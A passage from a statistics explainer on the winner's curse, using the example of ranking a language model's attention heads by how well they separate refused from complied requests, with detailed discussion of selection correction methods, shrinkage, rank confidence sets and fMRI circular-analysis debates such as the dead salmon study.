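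For ten prompts per group, the inflation can be calculated exactly. If a head has nothing to do with refusal, all 184,756 ways of ordering ten refused and ten complied requests by score are equally likely. In 16.8 percent of these orderings, some cutoff sorts at least 15 of the 20 requests correctly, with either group on the high side. A cutoff fixed in advance at the head's median score would do as well only about 4 percent of the time, so searching for the best cutoff makes this apparent success about four times as common. In a model with 1,024 irrelevant heads, about 172 would have a cutoff that good.

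On average, the best cutoff for an irrelevant head correctly sorts 67 percent of the twenty requests but only 50 percent of new ones. With a hundred prompts per group, the apparent accuracy falls to about 56 percent. *A simulation study of cross validation* found a milder bias in simulated patient data. Using the best-looking cutoff overestimated the relative risk by about 10 percent. Cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses the cutoff on one part of the data and evaluates it on the rest, underestimated the relative risk by at most 5 percent.

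Heads with a real effect also do worse on new prompts than the researcher expects. If the scores in both groups are normal with equal spreads, a cutoff halfway between the averages misclassifies a share Φ(−d/2) of new prompts, where d is the true effect size. No other cutoff does better when the groups are equally common. Suppose a head has a true d of 0.5, and she selected it because its observed d was significant, at a typical value of 1.2. She would expect an error rate of 27 percent, but the best she can get on new prompts is 40 percent.

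The position of the cutoff is uncertain too. With its cutoff at 0.36, midway between averages of 0.42 and 0.30, the earlier monitor misclassifies 34 percent of each kind of request. An estimate of that midpoint from ten prompts per group has a standard error of 0.034. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the monitor misses 43 percent of the requests that the model would refuse and wrongly flags 27 percent of the others. The overall error rate barely changes, so a researcher who checks only accuracy may not notice the shift. The shift matters a great deal if missing a harmful request is worse than raising a false alarm.

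Royston, Altman and a colleague go further and argue that analyses should not split continuous variables in two at all, because doing so discards information and reduces power. Their advice applies more to studying heads than to building a monitor. A researcher can compare refused with complied requests without turning attention shares into "high" and "low", but a monitor has to flag a request or leave it alone, so it needs a cutoff.

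### Planning the next study from an observed d

A researcher aware of these problems may treat her twenty requests as a pilot and test the chosen head on new prompts. But if she uses the pilot's d to decide how many prompts to collect, the bias affects the new study too. With an observed d of 1.0, she would collect 17 prompts per group to reach the usual target power of 0.80. If the true d is 0.5, that sample size gives a power of only about 0.3, and the follow-up will probably find nothing significant.

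No significant pilot of this size could have led to an adequate plan. The observed d must reach 0.94 to be significant, so the plan would call for at most 19 prompts per group, when the study needs 64. With 19 per group, the power is 0.32. Planning from the average significant estimate, about 1.2, gives 12 per group and a power of 0.22.

The same thing can happen when nobody applies a significance test. In *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, Albers and Lakens (2018) studied what happens when researchers use a pilot to calculate the sample size for a main study and go ahead only if that size is feasible. A small observed effect requires a large sample, so the pilots that lead to a main study are mostly those that overestimated the effect, which the paper calls follow-up bias. In their simulations, main studies planned from small pilots had less power than intended even without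 publication bias. Part of the shortfall came from inaccurate effect-size measures, and they advise against planning with η², a common estimate of the share of variance that an effect explains.

For example, a researcher who can run at most 30 prompts per group will follow up only if the pilot's d is at least 0.74. If the true d is 0.5, about 30 percent of pilots with ten prompts per group exceed that value, and their average d is about 1.0, the value that led to the plan of 17. Her limit on prompts has acted as a threshold on d, though she may never have thought of it as one.

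Following up every pilot removes this bias, but the planned sample size still varies widely. The required number of prompts is proportional to 1/d², so an estimate near zero leads to an enormous planned study. With a true d of 0.5 and ten prompts per group, the middle half of the observed values runs from 0.19 to 0.81, and the corresponding plans range from about 420 prompts per group down to 25. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, prove that a sample size planned this way has no finite expected value, because estimates close to zero are not rare enough to offset the growth of 1/d².

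However, their simulations probably exaggerate the spread. For a pilot with 100 participants, their formula gives a standard error of 0.2 for the standardised effect, but the simulated estimates vary as if it were about 0.8. The factor of four matches the standard deviation they gave the simulated outcome, which suggests they did not divide by it. The proof does not depend on the simulations.

Liu and Yamamoto also criticise planning a main study only when the pilot looks promising, for instance when t is between 1 and 2. With ten prompts per group, this corresponds to an observed d between 0.45 and 0.89, which leads to a planned sample of roughly 20 to 80 prompts per group. The researcher could work out this range before running the model. She would also abandon many real effects, since a head with a true d of 0.5 gives a t below 1 in about 45 percent of pilots. Liu and Yamamoto recommend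 planning for an effect large enough to matter for the research question. A pilot can still be used to estimate the standard deviation, which it does much more reliably than it estimates d, and the researcher can then convert a d of 0.5 into percentage points of attention.

An inflated d causes a similar problem when researchers use it to choose the sample size for a replication. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, calculates that if the original studies had 50 percent power and only significant ones were published, replications that claim 80 percent power actually have about 51 percent. Readers may then take a non-significant result as evidence against the original effect. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, describes this happening in medicine, where a confirmatory trial is too small because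 the first estimate was inflated, and people conclude that the treatment failed to replicate.

If a replication must match an inflated effect size to succeed, collecting more prompts makes a head with a real effect more likely to fail. Suppose the first study reported a d of 1.0 for a head whose true d is 0.5. A replication that also has to reach 1.0 will succeed about 8 percent of the time with 17 prompts per group and almost never with a hundred.

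Simonsohn suggests giving the replication 2.5 times the original sample, which here means 25 prompts per group, whatever d the original found. If there is no effect, a replication of that size has an 80 percent chance of showing that any effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. He sets "reasonable" at 33 percent power, which for ten prompts per group means a d of about 0.7. The rule doesn't depend on the inflated estimate, but a replication that rejects 0.7 could still leave a medium effect possible. The researcher would learn that the first study was too weak to support its claim, but she needs to know more than that if a d of 0.5 would matter.

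### Correcting an estimate for having passed

If the researcher cannot collect more prompts, she can correct the estimate using the same data, provided she knows exactly what rule it had to pass. An ordinary estimate asks which true d makes the observed value most probable. A conditional estimate asks which true d makes it most probable among the values that could have passed. For a cutoff c in either direction, she chooses the δ that maximises

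$$L(\delta) = \frac{\varphi\left(\frac{\hat d-\delta}{SE}\right)}{1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-\delta}{SE}\right)+\Phi\left(\frac{-c-\delta}{SE}\right)}$$

The numerator measures how well δ fits the observed value, and the denominator is the probability that a head with this δ passes the cutoff. A head with a small true d rarely passes, but when it does, its observed value is usually just above the cutoff. An observed value just above the cutoff therefore suggests a small true d. The 95 percent interval contains every δ for which the observed value would not be unusually high or low among passing values.

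With ten prompts per group, a cutoff of 0.8 and a standard error fixed at 0.45 for simplicity, the results are:

| Observed d | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.0 to 1.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.7 |

The correction is severe near the cutoff and negligible far above it, so the researcher should not divide each estimate by the exaggeration ratio, which is an average over all significant results. Division would shrink an estimate of 1.8 by the same proportion as one of 0.85, although the 1.8 would have passed the cutoff even if sampling error had made it much lower.

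The intervals are also wide. A head that passed with an observed d of 1.0 may have no effect, or a true d of 1.8, more than twice the value Cohen called large. The conditional estimate can overcorrect. If a head with a true d of 0.8 has an observed d of 0.85, the ordinary estimate is nearly right and the conditional estimate is far too low.

The R package BUCSS (Anderson and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of correction to sample-size planning. In a three-group example from Lakens's *Sample Size Justification*, planning with the published effect gives 17 participants per condition, and planning with the corrected effect gives 73. Sometimes the corrected effect is zero, and the method can't give a sample size. Safeguard power is a simpler method that plans for the lower end of a 60 percent confidence interval. For an observed d of 1.0 from ten prompts per group, the lower end is 0.6. Planning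 for that effect leads to 45 prompts per group, which gives a power of about 0.65 if the true d is 0.5. Lakens considers both methods more conservative than using the uncorrected estimate, but not necessarily more accurate.

All of these corrections are valid only if the researcher followed the selection rule in the formula. If she moved the cutoff to 0.8 after seeing the values, or tried several head scores and kept the best, the denominator no longer matches how she chose the head, and the correction is too weak. The corrections also don't cover picking the largest of 1,024 values, which requires a method that accounts for all the heads.

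### When a fixed cutoff is defensible

A researcher who fixes a conventional cutoff such as 0.8 before seeing any scores can't later move it to include a favourite head. The cutoff is defensible as a screen if the heads that pass are then tested on new prompts, because a false positive adds only some extra computation. Testing 101 heads to find ten real ones may be preferable to testing all 1,024. The researcher should report the group sizes and the number of heads that would pass by chance. She can easily calculate that number if the prompts are independent and the scores are roughly normal, and can otherwise estimate it by shuffling the group labels.

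The cutoff is easier to defend if it comes from the research question rather than from Cohen's labels. Lakens recommends starting from the smallest effect size of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would matter. For a monitor, the researcher could calculate this from the error rate she can tolerate. An error rate of 20 percent on each kind of request requires a true d of about 1.7, so a head that barely reaches 0.8 would be too weak for her monitor even if the estimate were exact.

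Fixing the cutoff beforehand doesn't remove the winner's curse, since the values that pass are inflated just as much. It also doesn't show that a passing head's true d is above the cutoff. For that, the researcher would have to test against 0.8 instead of zero. With ten prompts per group, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would require an observed d of about 1.7, even for a single head chosen in advance.

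## What happens when many heads are ranked by noisy effect sizes

The winner's curse also applies when a researcher ranks the heads and keeps the top k instead of choosing a cutoff. The lowest d on the shortlist then acts as a cutoff set by the data, and the first-ranked head is the one with the largest d out of 1,024.

### The largest of 1,024 estimates

Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads has any true effect and that their errors are independent. With ten prompts per group, the largest |d| is typically about 1.8, and in nine studies out of ten it falls between 1.5 and 2.4. A single head chosen in advance would have a |d| of 1.8 or more in fewer than one study in a thousand, but the researcher is picking the largest of 1,024 values. With a hundred prompts per group, the largest |d| is typically about 0.5.

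With ten prompts per group, the twentieth head in this list has a |d| of about 1.15, the hundredth about 0.8, and a head in the middle about 0.3. Every true d is zero, so ranking the heads by |d| ranks them by error, with the largest errors at the top. When some effects are real, the ranking also favors heads whose error inflates d. A head with a true d of 0.8 would need an observed d of about 1.8, more than twice its true value, to come first among these 1,024.

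If the researcher ranks heads from the most positive d to the most negative, the d values at both ends of the list are too extreme. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) describes this in league tables of neighbourhoods and firms, where estimates for highly ranked units are biased upward and those for low-ranked units are biased downward.

All heads process the same requests, so their errors are usually correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances for a large error. If the 1,024 heads formed 100 clusters whose members all had the same error, the largest |d| would typically be about 1.4 instead of 1.8. With only 30 clusters, it would still be about 1.1. The largest |d| depends only weakly on the number of independent chances, so the top effect sizes stay considerably inflated even when errors are strongly correlated.

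A cluster that reaches the top ten by chance can also look convincing, because a researcher may count its heads as ten pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

### Putting two heads in the right order

Even two heads are hard to order with small groups. Suppose one has a true d of 0.8 and the other 0.5. The difference between their observed values varies around 0.3 with a standard error of

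$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1 SE_2}$$

where r is the correlation between the two errors. With ten prompts per group and independent errors, this is 0.65. The stronger head therefore comes out ahead with probability Φ(0.3/0.65), or about 68 percent, when tossing a coin would give 50. To get the order right 95 percent of the time, the researcher needs about 127 prompts per group.

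Shared prompts can raise or lower these figures:

| Correlation between errors | Right order with 10 per group | Prompts per group for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 65% | 190 |
| 0 | 68% | 127 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 64 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 13 |

When an unusual request raises both heads' scores, much of the error cancels in the comparison, but the errors add up if it raises one score and lowers the other. The researcher can check which is more likely by using the correlation between the two heads' scores within each group as a rough estimate of r. Two heads that behave almost identically are easier to order than the calculation that assumes independent errors suggests, although their order may not matter much.

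Ranking heads in the wrong order may also do little harm. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test several treatments and deploy the best-looking one. It measures the loss from a wrong choice by regret, the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. For two options, the average regret is the gap between them times the probability of choosing the worse one, which here gives 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.10. Heads with similar true values often swap places, but little is lost when they do, and heads far apart rarely swap. With ten prompts per group and independent errors, the average regret for a pair never exceeds about 0.11 for any gap, but it can be much larger when choosing the best of 1,024 heads.

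### Reliability and shrinkage

How far a researcher can trust the whole list depends on how much the heads really differ, compared with the error in their estimates. The reliability of the list is the true variance divided by the total variance:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true d values across heads. Suppose these are normally distributed around zero with τ = 0.3. The true variance is 0.09. With ten prompts per group the error variance is 0.20, so the reliability is 0.09/0.29 = 0.31, and more than two thirds of the variation in the list is noise. With a hundred prompts per group, the error variance falls to 0.02 and the reliability rises to 0.82.

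Multiplying an observed d by the reliability gives an estimate of the average true d behind it. An observed 1.5 shrinks to about 0.5 with ten prompts per group, and to about 1.2 with a hundred. The first figure is still slightly generous, because a very large d often owes something to a pooled standard deviation that came out too small. Allowing for this lowers it to about 0.4. With the same allowance, a typical list looks like this:

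| Place by \|d\| | Observed, 10 per group | Average true | Observed, 100 per group | Average true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.21 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 10th | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100th | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With ten prompts per group, the top-ranked head's effect size is overestimated by 1.7 and the hundredth's by 0.7. Their estimated effect sizes differ by more than 1.2, but their true values differ by 0.23 on average. The head with the largest true effect in such a model typically has a |d| of about 1.0, so a researcher who picks the top-ranked head gets about half of the available effect.

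Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes shrinkage. It is Bayesian because it combines each estimate with a prior distribution of true values, and empirical because the researcher estimates that distribution from the data. With 1,024 heads, she can estimate τ² by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the observed d values. Berman and colleagues describe a version that pulls each estimate toward the average estimate instead of toward zero.

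In small samples, a slight error in the sampling variance can make this subtraction misleading. With ten prompts per group and no true effects, the observed d values have a variance of 0.225, but the usual approximation gives 0.20. A researcher who subtracts 0.20 is left with 0.025 and wrongly concludes that the true values have a standard deviation of 0.16.

The method also assumes that all the heads' true values come from one distribution and that the researcher has its shape roughly right. A single normal distribution may fit attention heads poorly. In the ablation experiments described earlier, nearly all heads had almost no effect and a few had large ones. If 20 heads have a true d of 0.8 and the other 1,004 have a true d of zero, as in the earlier example, the true variance is only about 0.012. With a hundred prompts per group, the reliability is 0.38, so the method shrinks an observed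 d of 0.8 to 0.3, even for one of the 20. But a head with a true d of zero would almost never reach 0.8 with that many prompts, so the uncorrected value was the better estimate.

Mudd and colleagues designed their method for this problem. They prove that uniform shrinkage moves more extreme estimates further, without limit. Their estimator adds a factor for each experiment that weakens the shrinkage as the observed effect grows. For the head above, their formula gives 0.71 instead of 0.3. But when groups are small, it can't distinguish a head with a large true effect from one whose observed effect is large by chance. If the true effects are normally distributed with τ = 0.3, an observed 1.5 from ten prompts per group should shrink to 0.5 or less, but their formula gives 1.1. Which method does better therefore depends on the distribution of true effects, and twenty prompts provide little information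 about it.

Errors shared by all heads also cause trouble. If an odd request raises every head's d by 0.3, the variance between heads stays the same, so the researcher can't detect the shift from the estimate of τ. Because every head has the same group sizes, uniform shrinkage toward zero multiplies all the values by the same number, which makes the effect sizes more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged.

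According to Mudd and colleagues, a Bayesian estimate needs a further correction for selection if someone tests one fixed change repeatedly and estimates its effect only from the experiments that passed. No further correction is needed if the true values and the data vary together, as when a company tests many different product changes and launches those that do well. For attention heads, shrinkage can correct for picking the top of one list of 1,024, but it isn't enough on its own if a researcher tests the same head on ten sets of prompts and uses only the three sets where it ranked highly.

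### Estimating the effect of the winner

Another approach makes no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. In *Inference on Winners* (2023), Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey estimate the true effect of the top-ranked option. Its estimate had to exceed the runner-up's to rank first, so they treat the runner-up's estimate as a cutoff and correct for this selection. Their corrected estimate is the true effect for which the observed estimate would be the median of all estimates above the cutoff.

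The corrected estimate for the top-ranked head depends heavily on how close the second head is. Suppose the top head has an observed d of 1.8, the standard error is 0.45 and the errors are independent. If the second head has an observed d of 1.2, the corrected estimate is 1.7, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 2.7. If the second head is at 1.7, the corrected estimate falls to 0.5, with an interval from −5.7 to 2.5. Ranking first by a small margin is therefore weak evidence of a large effect, as is falling just above a fixed cutoff.

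An interval that extends down to −5.7 is too wide to be useful. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method unless there is a special reason to avoid it. The method starts from a very wide interval that is valid for all options at once, then applies the conditional calculation within it. For 1,024 independent heads, this would stop the lower end at about −0.3. The guarantee is weaker, however. The hybrid interval contains the winner's true effect in about 95 percent of studies overall, but possibly less often in studies where one particular head wins. A researcher who wants to make a claim about head 24 in layer 17 because it won needs the stronger, conditional guarantee.

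Their main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the others showed little effect. The government then tried to copy San Jose's programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135. The winner's curse seems an obvious explanation. In simulations based on the trial, the estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90 percent of the time, and the usual 95 percent interval contained the true effect less than 82 percent of the time.

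But when they applied the correction to the real data, the estimate changed by at most $3. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that selection hardly mattered, and they conclude that the curse can't by itself explain the failed replication. The original report gave no standard errors for the single sites, so they estimated these errors from its other results under restrictive assumptions. To overturn the conclusion, the errors would have to be at least 1.7 times as large as estimated, which would contradict the significance level reported for San Jose. For attention heads, too, a failed replication doesn't prove that the first result was lucky, because the prompts or the model may have differed in a way that changed the effect.

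In a second example, Andrews and colleagues picked the most promising neighbourhoods in 50 American regions by the later incomes of children who grew up there. The estimated gain from moving was 12.3 percentile points of income without correction, 10.3 with the hybrid method and 8.2 with the conditional method. The average interval widened from 1.1 points to 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional one. In simulations based on these data, 95 percent intervals from empirical Bayes with a normal prior contained the true value between 1 percent and just over 80 percent of the time, depending on the region. Coverage was lower on average where the normal distribution fitted badly.

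Shrinkage and the conditional method can disagree sharply. With a reliability of 0.31, shrinkage reduces an observed d of 1.8 to about 0.6, regardless of the runner-up's effect size, while the conditional estimate is 1.7 if the runner-up is at 1.2. Shrinkage assumes that heads with a true d near 1.7 hardly exist in such a model. If the researcher has good reason to believe this, the shrinkage estimate is better. Otherwise, the conditional interval of 0.4 to 2.7 more fairly represents what she knows.

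Researchers usually keep more than one head. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024) extend the problem to every unit whose rank falls in a chosen range, such as the top ten. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) also produces intervals for near-winners, and criticises earlier top-k methods because their intervals are just as wide when the winners are obvious.

### When correction helps

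Corrections add noise, so they can do more harm than good. Berman and colleagues compared nine methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting removed the bias best. It selects the winner on one half of the data, estimates its effect on the other half, repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the results. Several corrections still helped when the gap between the treatments was moderate. For gaps of 0.8 or more, they recommend the uncorrected estimate for every purpose they considered.

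The d in these simulations measures the gap between the two treatments, so the corresponding figure for a ranking is the gap between neighbouring heads. Heads with a d above 0.8 may therefore still need correction. If true values are normal with τ = 0.3, the two strongest of 1,024 heads typically differ by less than 0.1, so a list of heads is usually close to the tied case, in which correction helped most. The simulations covered at most ten treatments, though, so they don't show which method would work best for a thousand heads.

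Using all the data without correction gave the lowest regret throughout when the goal was to choose the winner rather than estimate its effect. Methods that split the data choose the winner from only half of it, so they make more mistakes. In the JOBSTART simulations, the true effect of the chosen site was over 25 percent smaller when the choice used half of the data instead of all of it.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, try to avoid this loss by drawing the winning set at random. High-scoring sets get much higher probability, so the selected heads are nearly always close to the best. Because they know the exact probability of each choice, they can correct for the selection. In their first simulation, the selected set was almost as good as an ordinary top k, and their intervals were about one-sixth as long as those from an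 older conditional method.

However, a researcher can't apply the method to a list she has already ranked in the ordinary way, because the randomness has to be part of the selection. She also needs to know how the heads' errors vary together. With 1,024 heads there are more than half a million pairs, and twenty requests are too few to estimate their correlations well.

### Confidence sets for ranks

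If a paper says that a head ranks first, that claim can be checked with a confidence set for the head's rank. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build such sets from differences between pairs. For each unit, they compute its difference from every other unit, with confidence intervals wide enough to hold for all the differences at once. They then count how many units are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. In an example with five areas, Trenton has the third-best estimate. One area is clearly better, one is clearly worse and the other two could be either, so Trenton's true rank could be 2, 3 or 4.

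They applied this to the 50 most populous American commuting zones, ranked by two measures of income mobility. On the precise measure, San Francisco came first, and its 95 percent confidence set ran from rank 1 to rank 4. The other measure used families who had moved and was much noisier. Seattle came first on that one, but its set ran from rank 1 to rank 44. With the noisier measure, they could not exclude any of the 50 places from the top five, and even at a confidence level of 5 percent they could exclude only eight.

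Attention heads measured on a few prompts resemble the noisy case. Suppose the true values are normal with τ = 0.3, the errors are independent, and heads are ranked from the most positive d to the most negative. With ten prompts per group, the confidence set for the rank of a typical first-placed head runs from 1 to roughly 950 out of 1,024. With a hundred per group, it still runs to roughly 240 if the researcher uses a simple correction for the 1,023 comparisons. The more refined procedure of Mogstad and colleagues would narrow these sets somewhat.

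An easy way to check a ranking is to resample the prompts many times and record how often each head lands in the top ten. Mogstad and colleagues show that confidence sets for ranks built from this kind of bootstrap don't reach their stated coverage when there are more than two units and some true values lie close together, as they must among a thousand heads. Resampling can still reveal that a list is unstable, but when a list looks stable, the percentages overstate the evidence for it.

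### Separation and contribution

Unlimited prompts would make the ranking exact, but it would still order the heads by how well their scores separate the two groups, not by how much they contribute to refusals.

Suppose removing head A lowers the logit of a refusal by an average of 0.03 in refused requests and 0.01 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its d is 2. Removing head B lowers the logit by 1.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.25, so its d is 0.8. Head A ranks above head B, although the difference between the two groups of requests is fifty times as large for B.

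Ranking by the raw difference fixes this example but adds another bias. The error of a raw difference grows with the standard deviation, so the heads with the most variable scores reach the top by chance. With ten prompts per group, an irrelevant head as variable as B would show a difference of more than 0.56 logits, over twenty times head A's true difference, in about a third of studies. Plotting each head's d against its raw difference shows both problems. Heads high on both measures are the best candidates, though selecting on two measures from the same twenty prompts still inflates both.

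### Ranking as triage

Researchers may use the ranking only to decide which heads to examine first, and rely on a later experiment to rule out the false leads. For this purpose, the values of d can be badly inflated as long as the useful heads tend to rank near the top.

The defence can be tested on the model in which 20 heads have a true d of 0.8 and 1,004 have none. On average, the shortlists contain this many of the 20:

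| Prompts per group | In the top 20 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 25 | 11 | 17 |
| 50 | 17 | 20 |

A random choice of 100 heads would contain two of the heads the researcher is looking for. The top 100 contains five times as many, even with only ten prompts per group. If the next step is ablation on twenty new prompts, testing these 100 heads takes 2,000 runs instead of the 20,480 needed to test every head. This reduction justifies using a rough ranking when the researcher can test a long shortlist. A top 20 from the same data is much less useful, since 16 of its heads are false positives.

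The larger problem is that many useful heads never reach the shortlist. With ten prompts per group and a true d of 0.8, half of the 20 useful heads are missing from the top 100, and no follow-up experiment on the shortlist will recover them. If their true d is 0.5, the top 100 contains only about five of them. A researcher who tests her shortlist and finds three heads that matter therefore can't conclude that the model's refusals depend on only three heads.

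For attention scores, adding prompts often takes little compute. Going from ten to fifty prompts per group takes only 80 more runs of the model, and the shortlist then includes nearly all the heads with a d of 0.8. Finding fifty independent requests that the model refuses may be harder.

Ablation scores take more compute, but the researcher can decide how many prompts to run for each head. In *MUSE* (2025), Xu, Qian and Gao show that reliably choosing the better of two treatments requires a fairly even split of the data between them, while precisely estimating the chosen treatment's effect requires more data on that treatment. Triage should therefore spread its runs evenly across the heads, and the follow-up should concentrate them on the few that remain.

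## Inflation measured in brain imaging, psychology and prompt selection

The calculations so far assume well-behaved scores and mostly independent errors. Researchers in other fields have measured the same inflation on real data, usually by selecting on one set of observations and measuring the effect again on another. Brain imaging is the closest parallel to choosing attention heads. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers often scan fewer than twenty people and search for voxels that respond differently under two conditions.

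### Selecting and testing on the same scans

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated the problem with a real experiment. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each one was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers took a region at the underside of the brain and kept every voxel that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

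When they replaced the scans with random numbers, the accuracy was just as high. Splitting the runs had not helped, because they had already used all the runs to choose the voxels. This selected voxels whose random fluctuations happened to agree in both halves. Once they chose voxels on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgment task also fell to chance, so selection had produced that finding entirely. Accuracy for the kind of object was still significant, at about 75 percent, so that finding was real but selection had exaggerated it.

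The researcher with 1,024 heads could easily make this mistake. Suppose she computes d from all twenty requests, keeps the heads where it is at least 0.8 in either direction, and then checks them by computing d separately on each half of the same requests. For an irrelevant head that passed the selection, d will have the same sign in both halves about 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without selection.

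A second demonstration shows that correcting for the number of tests does not prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by the difference between A and D, using a properly corrected threshold, and then compared A with B on the same data. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the measured difference was significant at the 5 percent level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels whose values in A were high by chance were more likely to pass the threshold, which made A look stronger than B.

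A selection rule that looks neutral can still bias the comparison when the groups are unequal in size. A researcher might keep the heads that attend most to the harmful phrase, ranked by the midpoint of the two group averages, and then compute d. This does no harm when the groups are equal in size and have similar spreads. With 6 refused requests and 54 complied ones, however, the refused average is much noisier, so heads whose refused average is high by chance tend to pass. By the formula in Kriegeskorte and colleagues, the error in her selection score then correlates at 0.8 with the error in the difference she is testing. The correlation is zero if she instead ranks heads by their average over all 60 requests, weighting each request equally.

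Kriegeskorte and colleagues also surveyed 134 fMRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They don't conclude that the 57 studies were wrong, since the circular result was not always central and the distortion may often have been small. The survey can't show how much circular analysis inflated the published effects.

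### The dispute over brain and personality

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) started from published correlations that seemed too large. In one study of 13 people, distress at being left out of a game correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Measurement error weakens correlations, so the expected correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality questionnaires at about 0.8 and that of voxel measurements at about 0.7, so the expected correlation would be at most 0.74 even if the underlying relationship were perfect.

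*Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies* surveyed the researchers behind 55 papers, which contained 274 significant correlations, about how they had calculated them. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. These analyses produced most of the implausibly high correlations. In a later count, published in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), such analyses accounted for 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74.

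Vul and colleagues also simulated the procedure on pure noise, with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. The selected voxels correlated with the imaginary personality measure at about 0.8, and the scatter plots looked convincing, without obvious outliers. Similarly, a plot of the twenty scores for a top-ranked head can show that one odd request produced a large d, but not that the researcher picked the head from a thousand.

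Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the studies in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. Lieberman had co-written the study that reported the correlation of 0.88. They argued that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step test of where a correlation exists, and that the reported values merely describe what the test found. They accepted that such values are biased upward, but calculated from the survey by Vul and colleagues that the bias was only about 0.12. Their simulation suggested that studies of typical size rarely produce large correlations from noise alone.

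The studies in the survey averaged 18 participants, but Vul and colleagues replied that those with correlations of 0.8 averaged only 12 and had at most 16, which weakens the point about typical size. To pass a one-sided test at p < 0.01, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 with ten people, but only about 0.54 with eighteen.

The estimate of 0.12 is also doubtful. It is the average circular correlation minus the average independent one, and most of the independent correlations had also been selected for significance, because journals favour significant results. If both averages are inflated, their difference measures only the extra inflation from circular analysis. Lieberman and colleagues suggested that the independent values were instead too low, because of how researchers had chosen the regions. Vul and colleagues tested this by comparing them with correlations from regions defined by anatomy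 alone, and did not find that the independent values were lower.

Only one available reanalysis measured the inflation directly. Poldrack and Mumford recalculated a circular correlation of about 0.81 using cross-validation across scanner runs, and it fell to about 0.56. Vul and colleagues describe this as an overestimate by at least a factor of two "as measured by r". The share of variance explained does fall by more than half, from 66 to 31 percent, but the original correlation was only 1.4 times the cross-validated one. Converted to Cohen's d, the two correlations are about 2.8 and 1.4, so d also halves. Both estimates come from the same people, so 0.56 may still be too high for new participants.

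The claim that the correlations were only descriptive doesn't fit how researchers used them. In a 2005 paper, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute wrote that activity in one brain area explained 74 percent of the variance in how accurately people sensed signals from their own bodies, against 16 percent for a questionnaire on neuroticism. Only the brain figure came from a search over many voxels, so the comparison favoured the brain measure. Comparing the best of 1,024 heads with a single baseline fixed in advance, such as the length of the request, would be unfair in the same way.

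Circular selection can also make two groups look different. In a study of jealousy that Vul and colleagues discuss, activity in one area correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the exact voxel because of its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. If someone picks a head for its large d on English requests and then finds a small d on Spanish ones, the head may look specific to English for the same reason.

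### The dead salmon and stricter thresholds

In a famous demonstration that brain imaging can show an effect where none exists, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009). According to Scientific American's *The Mind-Reading Salmon*, parts of its brain appeared to respond, with a p-value below 0.001. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 should pass that threshold by chance. Science News reported in *Trawling the brain* that no active regions remained after Bennett and colleagues applied a statistical check for chance results.

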